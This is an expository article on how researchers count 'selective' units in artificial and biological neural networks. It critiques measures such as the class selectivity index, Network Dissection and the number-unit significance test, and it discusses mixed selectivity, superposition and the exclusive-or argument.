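# Counting selective units as evidence of what neural networks represent

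## Selective units and the argument from their number

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output using many simple processing elements called units, or artificial neurons. Some units respond strongly to inputs that have a certain property and weakly to the rest. Researchers search for such units, count them, and often treat the count as evidence that the network represents the property. For example, if many units in a vision network respond to particular numbers of objects, researchers may conclude that the network has a sense of number. The practice came from neuroscience, where physiologists have long recorded from single brain cells and named them after whatever makes them fire. This inference depends on several assumptions, most of which researchers in both fields have disputed.

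### Basic terms

A layer is one stage of a network's processing. AlexNet, a 2012 image-classification network still used as a test case in research on number, has eight layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every input. A unit is one position in that list, and its activation is the number at that position for a given input. For example, a unit in AlexNet's fifth layer might have an activation of 3.1 for a picture of twelve dots and 0.2 for a picture of two dots.

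A feature is a property of the input or task whose representation is being studied, such as the number of dots in a picture. To measure a unit's response to that number, a researcher averages the unit's activation over many pictures with one dot, then over many with two, and so on, and plots the averages as the unit's tuning curve. If the curve peaks at twelve and falls off on either side, twelve is the unit's preferred number. A unit is selective if its response varies with the feature strongly enough to pass a stated test, though the formula for the test differs between studies. The unit count is the number or share of units that pass.

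Linear decoding uses a whole layer at once. The researcher fits one weight per unit so that the weighted sum of the activations predicts the feature, then checks the prediction on inputs not used in the fitting. Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense*, fitted a linear classifier to AlexNet's fifth layer to pick which of two pictures held more dots. It was right 85.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Researchers who study language models usually call such a classifier a probe.

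Ablation means removing a unit, for example by fixing its activation at zero, and measuring how the output changes. In a counting network, a researcher might zero the unit that responds most strongly to twelve dots and see whether the network gets worse at telling twelve dots from eleven.

An untrained network, which has the same architecture as the trained one but keeps its initial random weights, serves as a baseline. Comparing the two can weaken arguments that rely on counts. By Cho and colleagues' test, 7.7% of the units in the fifth layer of an untrained AlexNet were selective for number, compared with 5.7% after the network had learned to classify natural photographs.

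### From named cells to named units

In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported cells in the visual cortex of cats that fired when an edge appeared at a particular place in the animal's view. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, call this perhaps the most famous use of receptive-field analysis, the search for the stimulus that makes a cell respond most strongly. Neuroscientists came to think of these cells as edge detectors, which goes beyond what the recordings showed. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) point out in *Use and usability* that such a cell could equally represent an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects in the world, or a small piece of texture, since its activity correlates with all of them.

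Place cells in the hippocampus of rats and mice are named for firing when the animal is in one part of its surroundings. Neuroscientists have also interpreted their activity as representing routes through a maze that the mouse imagines but has never taken, so this name too may describe only part of what the cells do.

The idea that a cell could stand for something as specific as a person dates from the 1960s. Jerzy Konorski predicted "gnostic" cells for complex stimuli such as faces and hands, and Jerome Lettvin gave the idea its lasting name, "grandmother cells", in a joke he told students at MIT in 1969. *The Value of Failure in Science*, a history of the term, retells the joke, in which a neurosurgeon removes the brain cells that encode a patient's memory of his mother. The patient still understands what a mother is but has lost all associations with his own, and the surgeon, encouraged,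 moves on to grandmother cells. The surgeon's experiment is decisive because he removes the cells and sees what the patient loses.

The best-known real example was named on the basis of recordings alone. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, a review of work with epilepsy patients who had electrodes implanted deep in the brain, describes a cell that responded to different pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston. The cell did not respond when she stood next to Brad Pitt, but it did respond to her co-star Lisa Kudrow in a picture without Aniston. A smaller set of test pictures would not have revealed this. Such cells are now called concept cells, and researchers dispute whether they are grandmother cells. Roy (2013), in *An extension of the localist representation theory*, lists Barlow and Bowers among those who say that grandmother cells exist, and Quian Quiroga,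 whose work is usually cited for concept cells, among the opponents.

Researchers have applied the same method and vocabulary to artificial networks. They synthesise the image that most activates a unit. Barrett and colleagues describe a progression much like the one in the visual cortex, from edges in the early layers to textures in later ones and whole object categories in the last. They liken the units selective for object categories to concept cells. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, trace the measurement of selectivity in artificial units directly to neuroscience. Their examples include units selective for cat faces and human bodies, and a "sentiment neuron" in a language network trained only to predict text.

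Selective units are easier to count in artificial networks than in brains. A physiologist samples a small part of a very large population of cells, whereas someone with an artificial network can measure every unit in a layer for any input and report the exact share that are selective. Researchers studying number began doing this early. In 2019 Nasr and colleagues reported number-selective units in a network that had learned only to recognise objects, and in 2021 Kim and colleagues found them in a network with random weights. Cho and colleagues now call such units the "standard unit-level criterion of number sense".

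### Two senses of "represents"

"The network represents X" can mean that the network's activations carry information about X. It can also mean that changing that information would change the network's behaviour.

Baker and colleagues draw a finer distinction among representation as information, as usable information, and as information in actual use. They place linear decoding in the second category. A successful linear decoder shows that the information is present in a format simple enough for another part of the system to read, but not that any part does read it. The first sense is so permissive that any non-constant function of the input counts as a representation of it. In this sense, a person's heart rate represents their excitement.

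Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, give a case, small enough to check by hand, where the information is present and the behaviour does not depend on it. The network adds three whole numbers *i*, *j* and *k*, each between 0 and 9. It has three hidden units:

- h₁ = i + j
- h₂ = i + j + k
- h₃ = k

The output is 0·h₁ + 1·h₂ + 0·h₃, which equals h₂. For the input (1, 2, 3), the hidden units take the values 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6. Changing h₁ to 0 or 500 leaves the output at 6. Yet h₁ tracks i + j and h₃ tracks k without error, so both units would pass any reasonable test of selectivity for those quantities, and a decoder would recover both perfectly.

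The network in this example does not add the first two numbers and then add the third. Someone who found one unit for i + j and another for k would naturally conclude that it does, because h₁ + h₃ also equals the right answer. The information is relevant to the task and in a convenient format, but the network does not use it.

Geiger and colleagues chose those weights to make a point, but Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found something close to such idle units in a network that had learned to count. Their network was a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and keeps a vector of activations (a token) for each patch, plus one extra token, CLS, that gathers information for the answer. They trained it to count black squares and rectangles, from one to ten, until it made no errors. At each layer, they used linear probes to measure how well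 the count could be read from the tokens of patches that contained an object. They also used activation patching, which copies a token from the run on one image into the run on another, to test whether the token affected the answer.

In the final layers, the probes read the count from object tokens with over 90% accuracy, but patching those tokens no longer changed the answer. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly, but copying a token from a two-object image into a one-object run could change the answer from 1 to 2. Huang and Chang suggest that the CLS token has already settled on its prediction by the final layers, so information still in the object tokens can no longer affect it. They call this account preliminary. The evidence comes from a single trained model and twenty pairs of simple synthetic images, which is enough to show that decodability and causal effect can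 diverge in a trained network but gives little indication of how often they do.

Some evidence suggests that the gap is common in language models. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed properties such as part of speech from the activations of BERT, an early language model. They found that how well a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much the model's task performance relied on it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examined a model that judged factual statements true or false. Many of the learned features to which a probe gave weight had little effect on the model's answer, though a smaller set influenced both the probe and the answer. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses for later testing by intervention.

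Neuroscientists have made such interventions in brains. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments from 1990 in which Salzman and colleagues electrically stimulated motion-sensitive cells in monkeys. The monkeys' reports of which way a pattern was moving shifted towards the direction to which the stimulated cells responded most strongly. This is evidence that the brain uses the cells' activity to judge motion, which even a sharp tuning curve cannot provide.

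A unit count summarizes many tuning curves, so on its own it is evidence about what information the units carry. But the number hardly matters for showing that a layer carries information about a feature, because one unit that reliably tracks the feature is enough. Researchers who report the percentage of selective units in a layer and compare it with the percentage in another network also want to show that the network learned the feature, is good at tasks that involve it, or relies on it. Each of these claims needs further support.

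### The argument in five premises

Written out in full, the argument from counts runs roughly as follows.

1. The test picks out units that respond to the feature itself.
2. Their number exceeds what arises without relevant training.
3. More of them go with better performance.
4. The network uses them.
5. Single units are the right parts to count.

Therefore the network represents the feature, and the count measures how far it does so.

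A unit that seems to respond to one feature may be responding to another, because features tend to vary together. A picture with more dots usually has more ink, and the dots usually spread over a wider area. Pohl and colleagues illustrate the problem with apples. If every red apple in an experiment is ripe and every green one unripe, a cell that responds to redness will seem to respond to ripeness. Researchers can address this by varying the two features independently. Studies of number do this by holding dot size, total area or overall extent fixed while the number changes, but these controls cover only the alternatives that researchers have thought of.

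The comparison with training involves two baselines that are easily confused. Some units pass any statistical test by luck. In a layer of 40,000 units, a test with a 1% false-positive rate would pass about 400 that have nothing to do with the feature. Other units do respond to the feature because of how random weights happen to combine the pixels, and only an untrained network shows how many. Leavitt and Morcos ask which baseline, if any, a finding of selective neurons presupposes, and whether exceeding it would mean much. In the AlexNet figures above, training did not raise the share of number units, but it sharpened the tuning of the units that passed.

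Showing that the number of selective units is linked to performance requires comparing many networks, since any two can differ in many ways. In the same AlexNet comparison, the share of selective units fell by about a quarter with training, while accuracy at picking the larger set of dots rose by less than one percentage point, from 84.5%. This result doesn't support the argument, but a single pair of networks can't refute it either. Even if the count and performance were reliably correlated, better training could produce both more selective units and better performance, with neither causing the other.

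Whether the network uses the units is a causal question, and the natural test is ablation. In a demanding version described by Leavitt and Morcos, removing units selective for curves should reduce accuracy on round objects in particular, and removing more selective units should reduce it more. A general drop in accuracy would be weaker evidence, since removing almost anything important could cause one.

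Since Hubel and Wiesel, neuroscientists have become more doubtful that single units are the right parts to count. Barrett and colleagues note that clearly tuned neurons are relatively uncommon, and that neurons with ambiguous tuning often hold a good deal of task-relevant information when researchers analyse them together. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) list grandmother neurons among the problems that neuroscience and the study of artificial networks now share.

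Few claims in the literature need all five premises, and much confusion comes from supporting a weak claim and then stating a strong one.

| Conclusion | What it needs |
|---|---|
| The activations carry information about the feature | Units that respond to the feature itself; one is enough, if it passes again on fresh inputs |
| Training produced the selectivity | The same, and a count above that of untrained networks |
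| The count predicts how well a network will perform | A relation between count and performance across many networks |
| The network's behaviour depends on the feature through these units | Units that respond to the feature itself, and evidence that the network uses them |
| The count measures how far training gave the network a representation that it uses to perform well | All five premises |

Some of the gaps in the right-hand column need explanation. A count could predict performance well even if the units in it responded to total dot area and the network never used them. A network might also rely heavily on units that happened to be selective before training because of their initial weights. A high count in untrained networks therefore refutes the claim that training produced the selectivity, but not the claim that the network uses the units.

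Researchers sometimes also infer from a low count that a network does not represent the feature. This inference depends most on the assumption about single units. It requires that the information could not be spread over many units that each respond too weakly or ambiguously to pass the test, and counting the units that pass gives no reason to believe this.

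## How a unit comes to be counted as selective

The choice of test can change the number of units counted as selective by a factor of a hundred. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) applied several measures to 2,239 units in AlexNet's seventh layer. Of these, 14 scored above 0.9 on one common measure of selectivity for object classes, and 1,487 scored above 0.9 on another.

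### Comparing class averages

The second of those measures is the class selectivity index. To compute it, a researcher averages the unit's activation over all images of each class and takes the class with the highest average as the preferred class. If μ_max is that average and μ_rest is the average for all the other classes, then

SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

On the selectivity index, a unit that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores 1. Morcos and colleagues applied the index to artificial networks in 2018. In *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) add a tiny constant to the denominator so that a unit that never responds scores 0 rather than an undefined zero divided by zero. They chose the index partly because it is differentiable, which let them train networks to be more or less selective. They also repeat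 the 2018 caveat that a unit with some information about many classes will score low.

A unit that responds to many classes can also score high. Suppose there are 100 classes, and unit A responds at 2.0 to one of them and at 0.5 to the other 99. Its index is (2.0 − 0.5) / (2.0 + 0.5) = 0.60. Unit B responds at 2.0 to ten classes and at 0.2 to the other ninety. If we take any one of the ten as its preferred class, its responses to the remaining 99 are nine at 2.0 and ninety at 0.2, which average about 0.36. Unit B's index is (2.0 − 0.36) / (2.0 + 0.36), or about 0.69. With a cut-off of 0.65, only unit B would count as class-selective, though it has no single preferred class.

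Real units behave like this too. Gale and colleagues computed the index for each unit's best and second-best classes. In the seventh layer, the averages were 0.848 and 0.831. One unit scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, but the most common class among the images that activated it most strongly was orangutans.

The index also depends on the unit's baseline. If we add 1.0 to every response of unit A, it separates its preferred class from the rest exactly as well as before, but its index drops from 0.60 to 0.33. Inactivity can raise the index. Gale and colleagues point out that a unit that stays at zero for every image but one gets the maximum index of 1 for that image's class. They also construct a unit with high activations for everything and slightly higher ones for a single class. Its index is only 0.06, even though all of its strongest responses are to that class.

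Another, smaller bias arises because the preferred class is by definition the one with the highest average. The index therefore can't be negative, and a unit with no real preference will score a little above 0 on any finite set of images. Choosing the preferred class using half of the images and computing the index on the other half removes this bias.

### One unit under several measures

Gale and colleagues showed AlexNet the photographs in ImageNet, a large collection sorted into 1,000 classes, and kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly. They then scored about 5,200 units in its last three hidden layers. Besides the index, they used these measures:

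- **Precision** is the share of the 60 most activating images that come from one class. In 2015 Zhou and colleagues used a version of this with human raters and called units above 0.75 "object detectors".
- **Recall at perfect precision** is the share of a class's images that activate the unit more strongly than any image from outside the class.
- **Maximum informedness** is the highest value of recall + specificity − 1 over all classes and thresholds. Recall here is the share of the class's images above the threshold, and specificity is the share of all other images below it.

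One unit in the sixth layer has a precision of 0.98 for Monarch butterflies, since 59 of the 60 images that activate it most show them. Its class selectivity index is 0.92. By either measure it looks like a butterfly detector, but a threshold that admits only those 60 images misses 95% of the 1,241 Monarchs in the photographs, and 72 Monarchs do not activate the unit at all. The threshold with the best informedness (0.82) includes far more Monarchs, but nearly all the images above it show something else.

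That last result is partly due to the rarity of Monarchs, which make up about one image in 580. If even a tenth of the other images exceed a threshold, that is some 72,000 images of other things against at most 1,241 Monarchs. The same unit would score much better in a test with ten equally common classes. Recall at perfect precision is a harsh standard too, since a single odd photograph can ruin the score. Still, the highest value anywhere in the network was 0.08, and it's hard to call a unit a detector for a class when 92% of the class's images activate it less than at least one image from another class does.

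The Monarch unit also shows how much zero responses contribute to the index. Its index of 0.92 means that its average response to Monarchs is 24 times its average response to other images. But the unit doesn't respond to about 83% of all images. Among the images that do activate it, the ratio is roughly 4 and the index is about 0.6.

The measures rank units in different orders, so choosing between them is not only a matter of where to put the cut-off. Across units, the index correlates at 0.38 with precision and at 0.14 with maximum informedness. The sixth-layer unit with the highest index, 0.93, had a precision of 0.01 when Gale and colleagues repeated the calculation with the top 100 images. Two papers that use different measures to count the "most selective" units in the same network may therefore be counting largely different units.

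Human judgement gives another count. Gale and colleagues synthesised images that strongly activate each unit and asked people whether the images showed a recognisable object, animal or place. In the fifth and sixth layers, fewer than 5% of units got a "yes" from at least 80% of the people who saw their images.

Gale and colleagues say that how selective a unit must be to count as an "object detector" is a question of terminology. Any count of object detectors therefore depends on how much selectivity its measure requires. A unit has high precision if the object is probably present when the unit is very active, and high recall if the unit is probably active when the object is present. To say that a network detects butterflies with these units, a researcher needs them to have both high precision and high recall.

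### Overlap, directions and walls

Network Dissection, a method that Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses the location of a unit's response as well as its strength. It applies to convolutional filters. A filter is a small pattern of weights that the network applies at every position in the image, and its responses form a map. The method compares the region where the filter is active with the region that people have labelled as, say, "bus", in about 60,000 images covering more than a thousand concepts. The score is intersection over union:

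IoU = (pixels in both regions) / (pixels in either region)

A filter counts as a detector for a concept if its score exceeds 0.04, which is a low threshold. If the bus region and the active region each cover 1,000 pixels, they need to share only 77, since 77 / (2,000 − 77) is about 0.04.

Gale and colleagues took all the filters that Network Dissection had labelled as bus detectors in one layer of each of three networks and rescored them on 100,000 ImageNet images, 300 of which showed buses. Two of the networks had been trained to classify scenes from the Places-365 dataset, and the third to classify ImageNet objects. Gale and colleagues list the filters' overlap scores, so readers can recount the filters with a stricter cut-off.

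| Network and training data | IoU of 0.04 or more | IoU of 0.10 or more | Precision above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, scenes | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| GoogLeNet, scenes | 17 | 8 | 0 |
| GoogLeNet, objects | 25 | 4 | 0 |

At the usual cut-off, the GoogLeNet trained on objects has more bus detectors than the one trained on scenes, but at a cut-off of 0.10 it has half as many. Which kind of training appears to produce more bus detectors therefore depends on the cut-off, even though the scores are the same.

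The zeros in the last column call for some caution because ImageNet gives each photograph a single label. Some "non-bus" images may therefore contain a bus in the background, and a filter that responds to it would unfairly lose precision. All the filters responded more strongly to buses on average, but the highest precision was only 0.58, and many filters scored below 0.10, which seems too low for unlabeled buses to explain.

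Tests for spatial units come from recordings in rats and mice. In *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, Luo, Mok and Love (2024) applied these tests to image-recognition networks. They placed a simulated agent at 289 points in a virtual room and fed the networks 24 views from each point, taken 15 degrees apart.

- A place unit has at least one active patch that covers between 10 pixels of the map and half of the area.
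- The head-direction score starts from the unit's average activation β_i in each direction α_i, taken over all locations. Each average becomes an arrow (β_i cos α_i, β_i sin α_i), and the score is the length of the mean of the 24 arrows.
- The border score compares the unit's average activation near a wall with its average in the centre. The unit keeps the highest of its four wall scores and counts as a border unit if that exceeds 0.5.

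Each of these measures can give misleading results. The head-direction score is zero for a unit that responds equally in all directions, because the arrows cancel. It is also zero for a unit that responds strongly to north and south but not at all to east and west, even though its activation carries a good deal of information about which way the agent is facing. A unit can pass on the border score at any one of four walls, so some units will pass because they respond to something that happens to be on one wall. A unit can also count as a "place unit" even if it is active across nearly half the room.

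### The test for number units

Studies of number mostly use a significance test. The standard version comes from Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019), in *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, who adapted it from recordings in monkeys. They showed an object-recognition network pictures with 16 different numbers of dots, from 1 to 30, in three styles:

- In the standard set, all dots had about the same radius.
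- In the first control set, the total area of the dots was always 1,200 pixels and the average distance between dots stayed within a narrow range.
- In the second control set, the items had various shapes, and for numbers above four their outer boundary was a pentagon of constant size.

With seven pictures for each of the 48 combinations (cells) of number and style, there were 336 pictures in all. Nasr and colleagues then ran a two-way analysis of variance on each unit. This treats every response as a sum of parts:

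response = overall mean + effect of number + effect of style + interaction + residual

The interaction is the part of the effect of number that differs between styles. If a unit's activation rises with number in the standard set but stays flat when total area is fixed, there is an interaction, and the unit is probably responding to area. The residual is the variation among pictures with the same number and style. For each effect, the analysis divides the variance due to that effect by the residual variance. The p-value is the probability of a ratio at least that large if the effect were absent. A unit counts as number-selective if p is below 0.01 for number and above 0.01 for both style and interaction.

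By this test, 3,601 of the 37,632 units (9.6%) in the network's last convolutional layer were number-selective. About 31% of these preferred a single dot and 78% preferred six or fewer, while only 19 units preferred 22.

If nothing about the pictures affected a unit, it would have a 1% chance of passing the condition on number and a 99% chance of passing each of the other two. If we treat the three conditions as independent, the probability of passing all of them is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.0098. We would therefore expect about 370 of the 37,632 units to pass by chance, and Nasr and colleagues found nearly ten times as many.

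If the p-values are accurate, this kind of luck cannot account for most of the count. The analysis assumes that residuals are roughly normal and equally spread in every cell, and a unit that stays at zero for many pictures violates both assumptions. Researchers can check whether the p-values are accurate by shuffling the picture labels and rerunning the whole test. The share of units that pass with shuffled labels is the real chance rate.

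The count also depends on what is treated as a unit. The 37,632 units are 768 filters, each copied at 49 positions with the same weights. If one copy passes, its neighbours are more likely to pass too. This doesn't change the expected number of units that pass by chance, but it makes the actual number vary more than it would if the units were independent. Leavitt and Morcos treat a filter's whole map as one unit, which would give this layer 768 units. Units that never respond to any picture can't pass, but they are still included in the total, which lowers the percentage that pass.

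A unit can also pass without having a peaked tuning curve. Any reliable difference among the 16 averages is enough, so a unit with a jagged curve can pass as easily as a smoothly tuned one. Nasr and colleagues report smooth curves after averaging over all units with the same preferred number, which evens out any irregularities in individual units.

### Why the count depends on the number of pictures

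To pass the number-unit test, a unit must show a significant effect of number, no significant effect of style, and no significant interaction between the two. Researchers then treat a nonsignificant result as if there were no effect, but a p-value above 0.01 may only mean that there were too few pictures to detect one.

Suppose a unit has a real but small interaction, with a variance one-twentieth of the residual variance. A standard power calculation gives it roughly a 70% chance of passing the interaction condition with seven pictures per cell. The same unit's chance falls below 5% with 20 pictures per cell and is practically zero with 80. More pictures also make weak effects of number easier to detect, which adds some units to the count, so the count could at first rise or fall. With enough pictures, however, every unit with any interaction drops out, no matter how strongly it responds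 to number.

Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the test on an object-recognition network of the same design with between 5 and 100 pictures per cell. About 2% of units passed at 20 pictures per cell, and none passed at 80. They conclude that the original result was an artefact of a small sample, and stress the mismatch between 336 pictures and 37,632 units. They also found that units pass in a network with random weights.

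Their result is important, but the mismatch doesn't explain it. Each unit gets its own test, so having more units produces more false positives without changing their share, which stays near 1% however many pictures there are. If the original 9.6% had been false positives, the share would have been about 1% with either seven or eighty pictures. Zero is lower than chance would produce among units that the pictures don't affect. The drop to zero implies that practically every active unit in the layer depends at least slightly on the style of the picture, and that seven pictures per cell were too few to show it.

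This is bad for the claim that the units respond to number regardless of appearance, but less so for the weaker claim that number explains most of the variation in some units' responses and style explains little. Significance tests can't settle the weaker claim, which requires effect sizes that show how much of each unit's variance is due to number, to style and to their interaction. A researcher could set a limit in advance, such as an interaction of at most 5% of the variance due to number, and count the units whose interaction is demonstrably below it. Under this rule, using more pictures would make the count more accurate instead of driving it towards zero.

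*Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* (Nasr and Nieder, 2021) is the nearest thing to a reply. It does not discuss the critique, but it repeats the test on the same kind of network with more pictures. The 600 pictures show zero to four dots in three styles, with 40 pictures for each combination of number and style. Based on Zhang and Wu's figures, one would expect fewer than 2% of units to pass, but 10.47% did.

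Two differences make this hard to read as a rebuttal. The pictures covered five numbers instead of sixteen. Also, because all pictures of zero dots are identical, Nasr and Nieder introduced variation by multiplying the output of every convolutional unit by a random factor with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.15. This noise increases the residual variance, which makes small effects of style and interaction harder to detect and so makes it easier for units to pass. They also report 9.3% for numbers from 0 to 30. Answering the critique would require showing that the count holds steady as the number of pictures increases, with the noise fixed.

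Cho and colleagues still use the original thresholds, without correcting for the number of units tested.

### What the stimuli leave out

Zhang and Wu also trained a network of the same design to name the number of dots in a picture. On pictures like those it was trained on, the network was right 95.6% of the time, and 68.4% of its units passed the test. About 60% still passed with 100 pictures per cell, so units can pass even when the sample is large.

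They then made dot sizes vary 50% more than in training. With this modest change, the share of number-selective units fell steadily as they added pictures and reached zero at 100 pictures per cell. The network still named the right number 64.2% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing among 16 answers. Its units therefore still carried information about number, though none did so independently of style.

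A narrow set of stimuli usually causes the opposite error, making a unit look more selective than it is. Unit B from earlier responds at 2.0 to ten classes out of 100. If a researcher tests it on only ten classes, and just one of them is among those it responds to at 2.0, the average response to the rest is 0.2 and the unit's index rises from 0.69 to 0.82. The researcher could not tell from these data that the unit responds just as strongly to nine untested classes.

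Correlated features are harder to rule out, because adding more pictures of the same kind doesn't help. Gale and colleagues suggest that the Monarch unit responds to some unknown visual feature that is more common in Monarchs than in other classes. In Luo and colleagues' virtual room, the agent sees objects fixed to the north wall mainly when it faces north, so a unit that responds to one of those objects could be mistaken for a head-direction unit. Even the controls for dot pictures are partial, since each style fixes some properties and lets others vary. When total area is constant, for example, individual dots must shrink as their number grows. The response of a unit sensitive to dot size would vary with number in that set but not in the standard one. Only the interaction test would exclude such a unit, and that test is weak with few pictures per cell.

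### What a paper needs to report

To interpret a count, and especially to compare it with a count from another network, a reader needs to know:

- whether a unit is a filter or a filter at one position, how many units there are, and how many never respond;
- the formula and the cut-off, with the counts at several other cut-offs;
- the number of stimuli in each condition, any noise added to the network, and how the count changes as the stimuli increase;
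- the size of each effect, including the effects that the researchers want to rule out;
- the share of units that pass when the labels are shuffled;
- how many of the units pass again, with the same preferred class or number, on new stimuli;
- which other features the stimuli varied independently of the one in question, and which they did not.

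## Mixed selectivity and what it adds to a population

The test for number units rejects any unit whose response also depends on the style of the picture, but a rejected unit can still carry information about number. Suppose two units have activations *n* + *s* and *n* − *s*, where *n* depends on the number of dots and *s* on the style. Both units fail the test, so the count of number units is zero. Yet their activations add up to 2*n*, so a linear decoder can read the number perfectly.

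Units like these have mixed selectivity, meaning their response depends on two or more task variables. In *The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries*, Kaufman, Benna and colleagues (2022) describe it as emerging as the norm in many brain areas. Neuroscientists now credit some kinds of mixing with making a population more flexible. If they are right, perhaps researchers should count the mixed units instead.

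### Pure, linear and nonlinear mixing

Take a task with two variables, *a* and *b*, each of which is either 0 or 1. The researcher records a unit's activation *r* over many trials and fits a regression:

r = β₀ + β₁a + β₂b + β₃ab + noise

The coefficient β₃ measures the interaction, meaning how much the effect of *a* changes when *b* changes. A unit is pure if β₃ is zero and only one of β₁ and β₂ is not. It is linear mixed if β₁ and β₂ are both nonzero and β₃ is zero, and nonlinear mixed if β₃ is nonzero. Here is one unit of each type, with its average activation in the four conditions:

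| Type | a=0, b=0 | a=1, b=0 | a=0, b=1 | a=1, b=1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Linear mixed | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Nonlinear mixed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

*Compositionality of social gaze in the prefrontal-amygdala circuits* separates recorded neurons with linear mixed selectivity from those with nonlinear mixed selectivity by comparing two regression models. The first predicts a cell's firing rate from what the animal is looking at and the social state. The second also includes the interaction between them.

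Studies disagree about how common linear and nonlinear mixing are. According to the review *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, recordings have found only marginal linear mixing, whereas Kaufman and colleagues cite reports of linearly mixed representations in several areas. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal* reports only limited nonlinear mixing in both areas. The tasks and areas differ, but the test probably contributes too. As with the number units, more trials reveal small interactions, so the test classifies more cells as nonlinear and fewer as linear.

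A cell's type of selectivity also depends on how the researcher describes the task. Kaufman and colleagues give the example of a cell that responds to both the size and the probability of a reward. The cell is mixed with respect to those two variables but may be pure with respect to the value of the action, which combines them.

The definition of mixed selectivity can greatly change how many units count as mixed. *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation* describes a recurrent network, one whose activations feed back into it over time, trained to judge either the colour or the motion of a stimulus depending on a cue. About 21.6% of its units respond to both the cue and the stimulus. The paper also classes three other groups as mixed: the 11.3% that respond to both red and green, the 21.8% that respond to both directions of motion,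 and the 11.6% that respond to both cues. But if colour, motion and cue are each one variable with two values, units in these three groups are not mixed just because they respond to both values. If the four groups don't overlap, 66% of units are mixed under the paper's definition and 22% under the narrower one.

### Polysemantic units and superposition

People who study language models more often speak of polysemantic units, which respond to several apparently unrelated features, such as French text and lists of chemical names. The idea overlaps with mixed selectivity, but the two are studied with different kinds of data. Experimenters studying mixed selectivity choose a few variables and present them in every combination. Natural text has many features, and many of them rarely occur together, so there may be no data to estimate their interaction.

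Superposition is a property of a whole layer. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for a layer that represents more features than it has dimensions. Its formal definition requires that the features' directions overlap and that a single decoder of a specified kind can still recover each feature to a specified accuracy.

A layer can be full of polysemantic units without any superposition. Suppose two units carry two features, *f*₁ and *f*₂:

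- h₁ = (f₁ + f₂)/√2
- h₂ = (f₁ − f₂)/√2

Both units respond to both features, but the feature directions are at right angles, and (h₁ + h₂)/√2 gives *f*₁ exactly. The feature directions are only rotated by 45 degrees from the single-unit axes.

Now suppose that a single unit has to carry both features in superposition, with h = f₁ − f₂, and that the features are never negative and rarely active together. Then max(0, h) recovers f₁ and max(0, −h) recovers f₂, except when both are active. Many artificial networks use the function max(0, x), known as ReLU, as their activation function. Shi and colleagues report that, as the features become rarer, a decoder with a ReLU recovers almost all of their variation, while the best linear decoder recovers only half.

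All three units in these examples are linear mixed. Counting them would not reveal which layer stores more features than it has units.

### The exclusive-or problem

The standard argument for nonlinear mixing uses the exclusive-or task, where the right answer is "yes" if exactly one of *a* and *b* is 1. Suppose a layer has a hundred units, each of which adds the two variables with its own weights, so that unit *k* has activation α_k a + β_k b + c_k. If none of the weights is zero, 100% of the units count as mixed.

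A linear readout takes a weighted sum of these activations and answers "yes" if the result is above zero. Since every unit is a sum of a term in *a*, a term in *b* and a constant, the readout has the same form, Aa + Bb + C, whatever weights it uses. To solve the task it must satisfy four conditions:

- for (0, 0): C < 0
- for (1, 0): A + C > 0
- for (0, 1): B + C > 0
- for (1, 1): A + B + C < 0

Adding the two middle conditions gives A + B + 2C > 0, while adding the other two gives A + B + 2C < 0. These contradict each other, so no readout gets all four conditions right. A readout with A = B = 1 and C = −0.5 gets three right and fails only on (1, 1). Adding more units of this kind would not let a readout get all four right.

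Adding one unit with activation *ab* is enough to solve the problem, though it raises the number of mixed units only from 100 to 101. The readout a + b − 2ab − 0.5 then equals −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5 in the four conditions, in the order listed above. A ReLU unit can supply the product, since max(0, a + b − 1) is 1 when both variables are 1 and 0 otherwise. A researcher who measured this unit before the ReLU would classify it as linear mixed, even though its output is nonlinear.

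Counting only the nonlinear units would not fix this. With fifty copies of the product unit, the layer would support exactly the same readouts as with one, apart from some averaging of noise. Kaufman and colleagues make the general point that adding cells with the same nonlinear component does not increase what they call the dimensionality of the representation.

Each condition is a point whose coordinates are the activations of all the units. Dimensionality here is the number of coordinate axes needed to locate all these points. With linear mixing, the four points of the exclusive-or task lie on a plane, and no straight line can separate one diagonal pair of a rectangle's corners from the other. The product unit moves one corner out of the plane, so the four points form a tetrahedron and a flat surface can separate them into any two groups.

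The gap between linear and nonlinear mixing widens quickly as a task gains variables. The last two columns below show how many ways there are to sort the conditions into "yes" and "no", and how many of those a linear readout can carry out if all mixing is linear.

| Binary variables | Conditions | Dimensions, linear mixing | Most dimensions possible | Ways to sort | Achievable with linear mixing |
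|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 16 | 14 |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 7 | 256 | 104 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 15 | 65,536 | 1,882 |

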